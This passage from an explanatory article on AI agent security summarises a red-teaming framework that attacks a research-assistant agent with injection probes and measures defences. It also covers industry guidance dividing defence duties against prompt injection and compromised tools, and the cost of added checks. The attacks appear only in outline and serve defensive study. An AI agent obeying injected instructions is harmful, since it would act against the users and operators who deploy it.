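Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, tested their framework on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that reasons through a question, uses tools and writes a report. Their list of security attributes adds authenticity and non-repudiation to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Non-repudiation means nobody can later deny having taken an action, which requires reliable logs.

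The framework has two phases. In the discovery phase, AI models attack the agent in a sandbox and judge the results under human oversight. The team uses injection probes to introduce attacks into the agent's workflow and evaluation probes to measure the attacks' effects. In the mitigation phase, the operator adds defences suited to the risks found and continues to monitor the agent.

This approach suits agents because a weakness in one component can cause harm in another. If a tool passes on untrusted text, for example, the flaw may look minor until another component acts on the text. Ghosh and colleagues accept CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, as a measure of security weaknesses, but don't think it is enough for judging harm to users. OWASP's severity score adds points for the agent's characteristics, whereas the probes follow an attack through the system, so the probes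 should help a developer more in deciding where to put a control.

The team published records of 10,796 complete runs. The security part has 2,596 attack runs without defences and 2,600 with them. The part on harmful content has 2,200 of each, and its defences include stricter prompts and guard models. The remaining runs are 800 attacks and 400 harmless tasks. The harmless tasks matter because a defence that refused every request would stop every attack but be useless.

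Ghosh and colleagues report that the tests found new risks, which they then mitigated. Running the same agent with and without defences supports such a claim much better than comparing documents does, and other researchers can check the published records for mistakes. But the evidence covers only one agent, and the companies that tested the defences have an interest in showing that they work. A research assistant does harm mainly through what it writes, so success there would be weak evidence that similar defences could stop the refund agent from making a bad payment. To find out, the shop would have to run its own version of the test, with attacks that try to move money.

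### Who has to act, and what it costs users

Even a well-tested control needs somebody to install it. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work according to what each party controls:

- **Model developers** assess how others are likely to use their models and train them to resist prompt injection.
- **Deployers** isolate the agent, limit its access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate.
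- **Third parties** that agents deal with, such as merchants and websites, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- **Users** decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to give it.

The brief also names the companies that make tools and the software around the model, but its list of responsibilities describes only what they supply and assigns them no duties. This omission is odd because the brief warns elsewhere that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions into the model.

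For the refund agent, the shop is the deployer and also chooses the permissions, so it does most of the work. This division of responsibility is less fair to someone with a personal assistant. The possible damage does grow with the permissions a user grants, as the brief says, but many users can't judge what a permission exposes. The developers in the forum also benefit when users bear part of the responsibility. The brief does recognise that users differ in skill and need help to understand the risks.

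Tighter controls make agents less convenient. The brief discusses permissions that an agent receives for one task and loses immediately afterwards. Such permissions work less well for a recurring job, such as updating a calendar every day from a user's inbox, because the user may have to grant the same permission every morning. The refund agent avoids this problem because the authorisation server can issue a new credential for each case without asking anyone. Blocking one of Willison's three dangerous powers also makes an agent less useful. For example, an assistant that reads email only from trusted senders will miss a message from a new client.

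The brief concludes that fixed rules alone may not give the right balance between security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that detect attacks. It tells deployers to weigh the costs but doesn't explain how, though the shop could start with its own figures. If an employee earns $25 an hour and spends an hour a day on the 30 refunds that the refund service can't settle, the checks cost $25 a day. Preventing one $2,280 fraud every 91 days would cover that. This estimate leaves out the sales lost when honest customers give up waiting and shop somewhere else.
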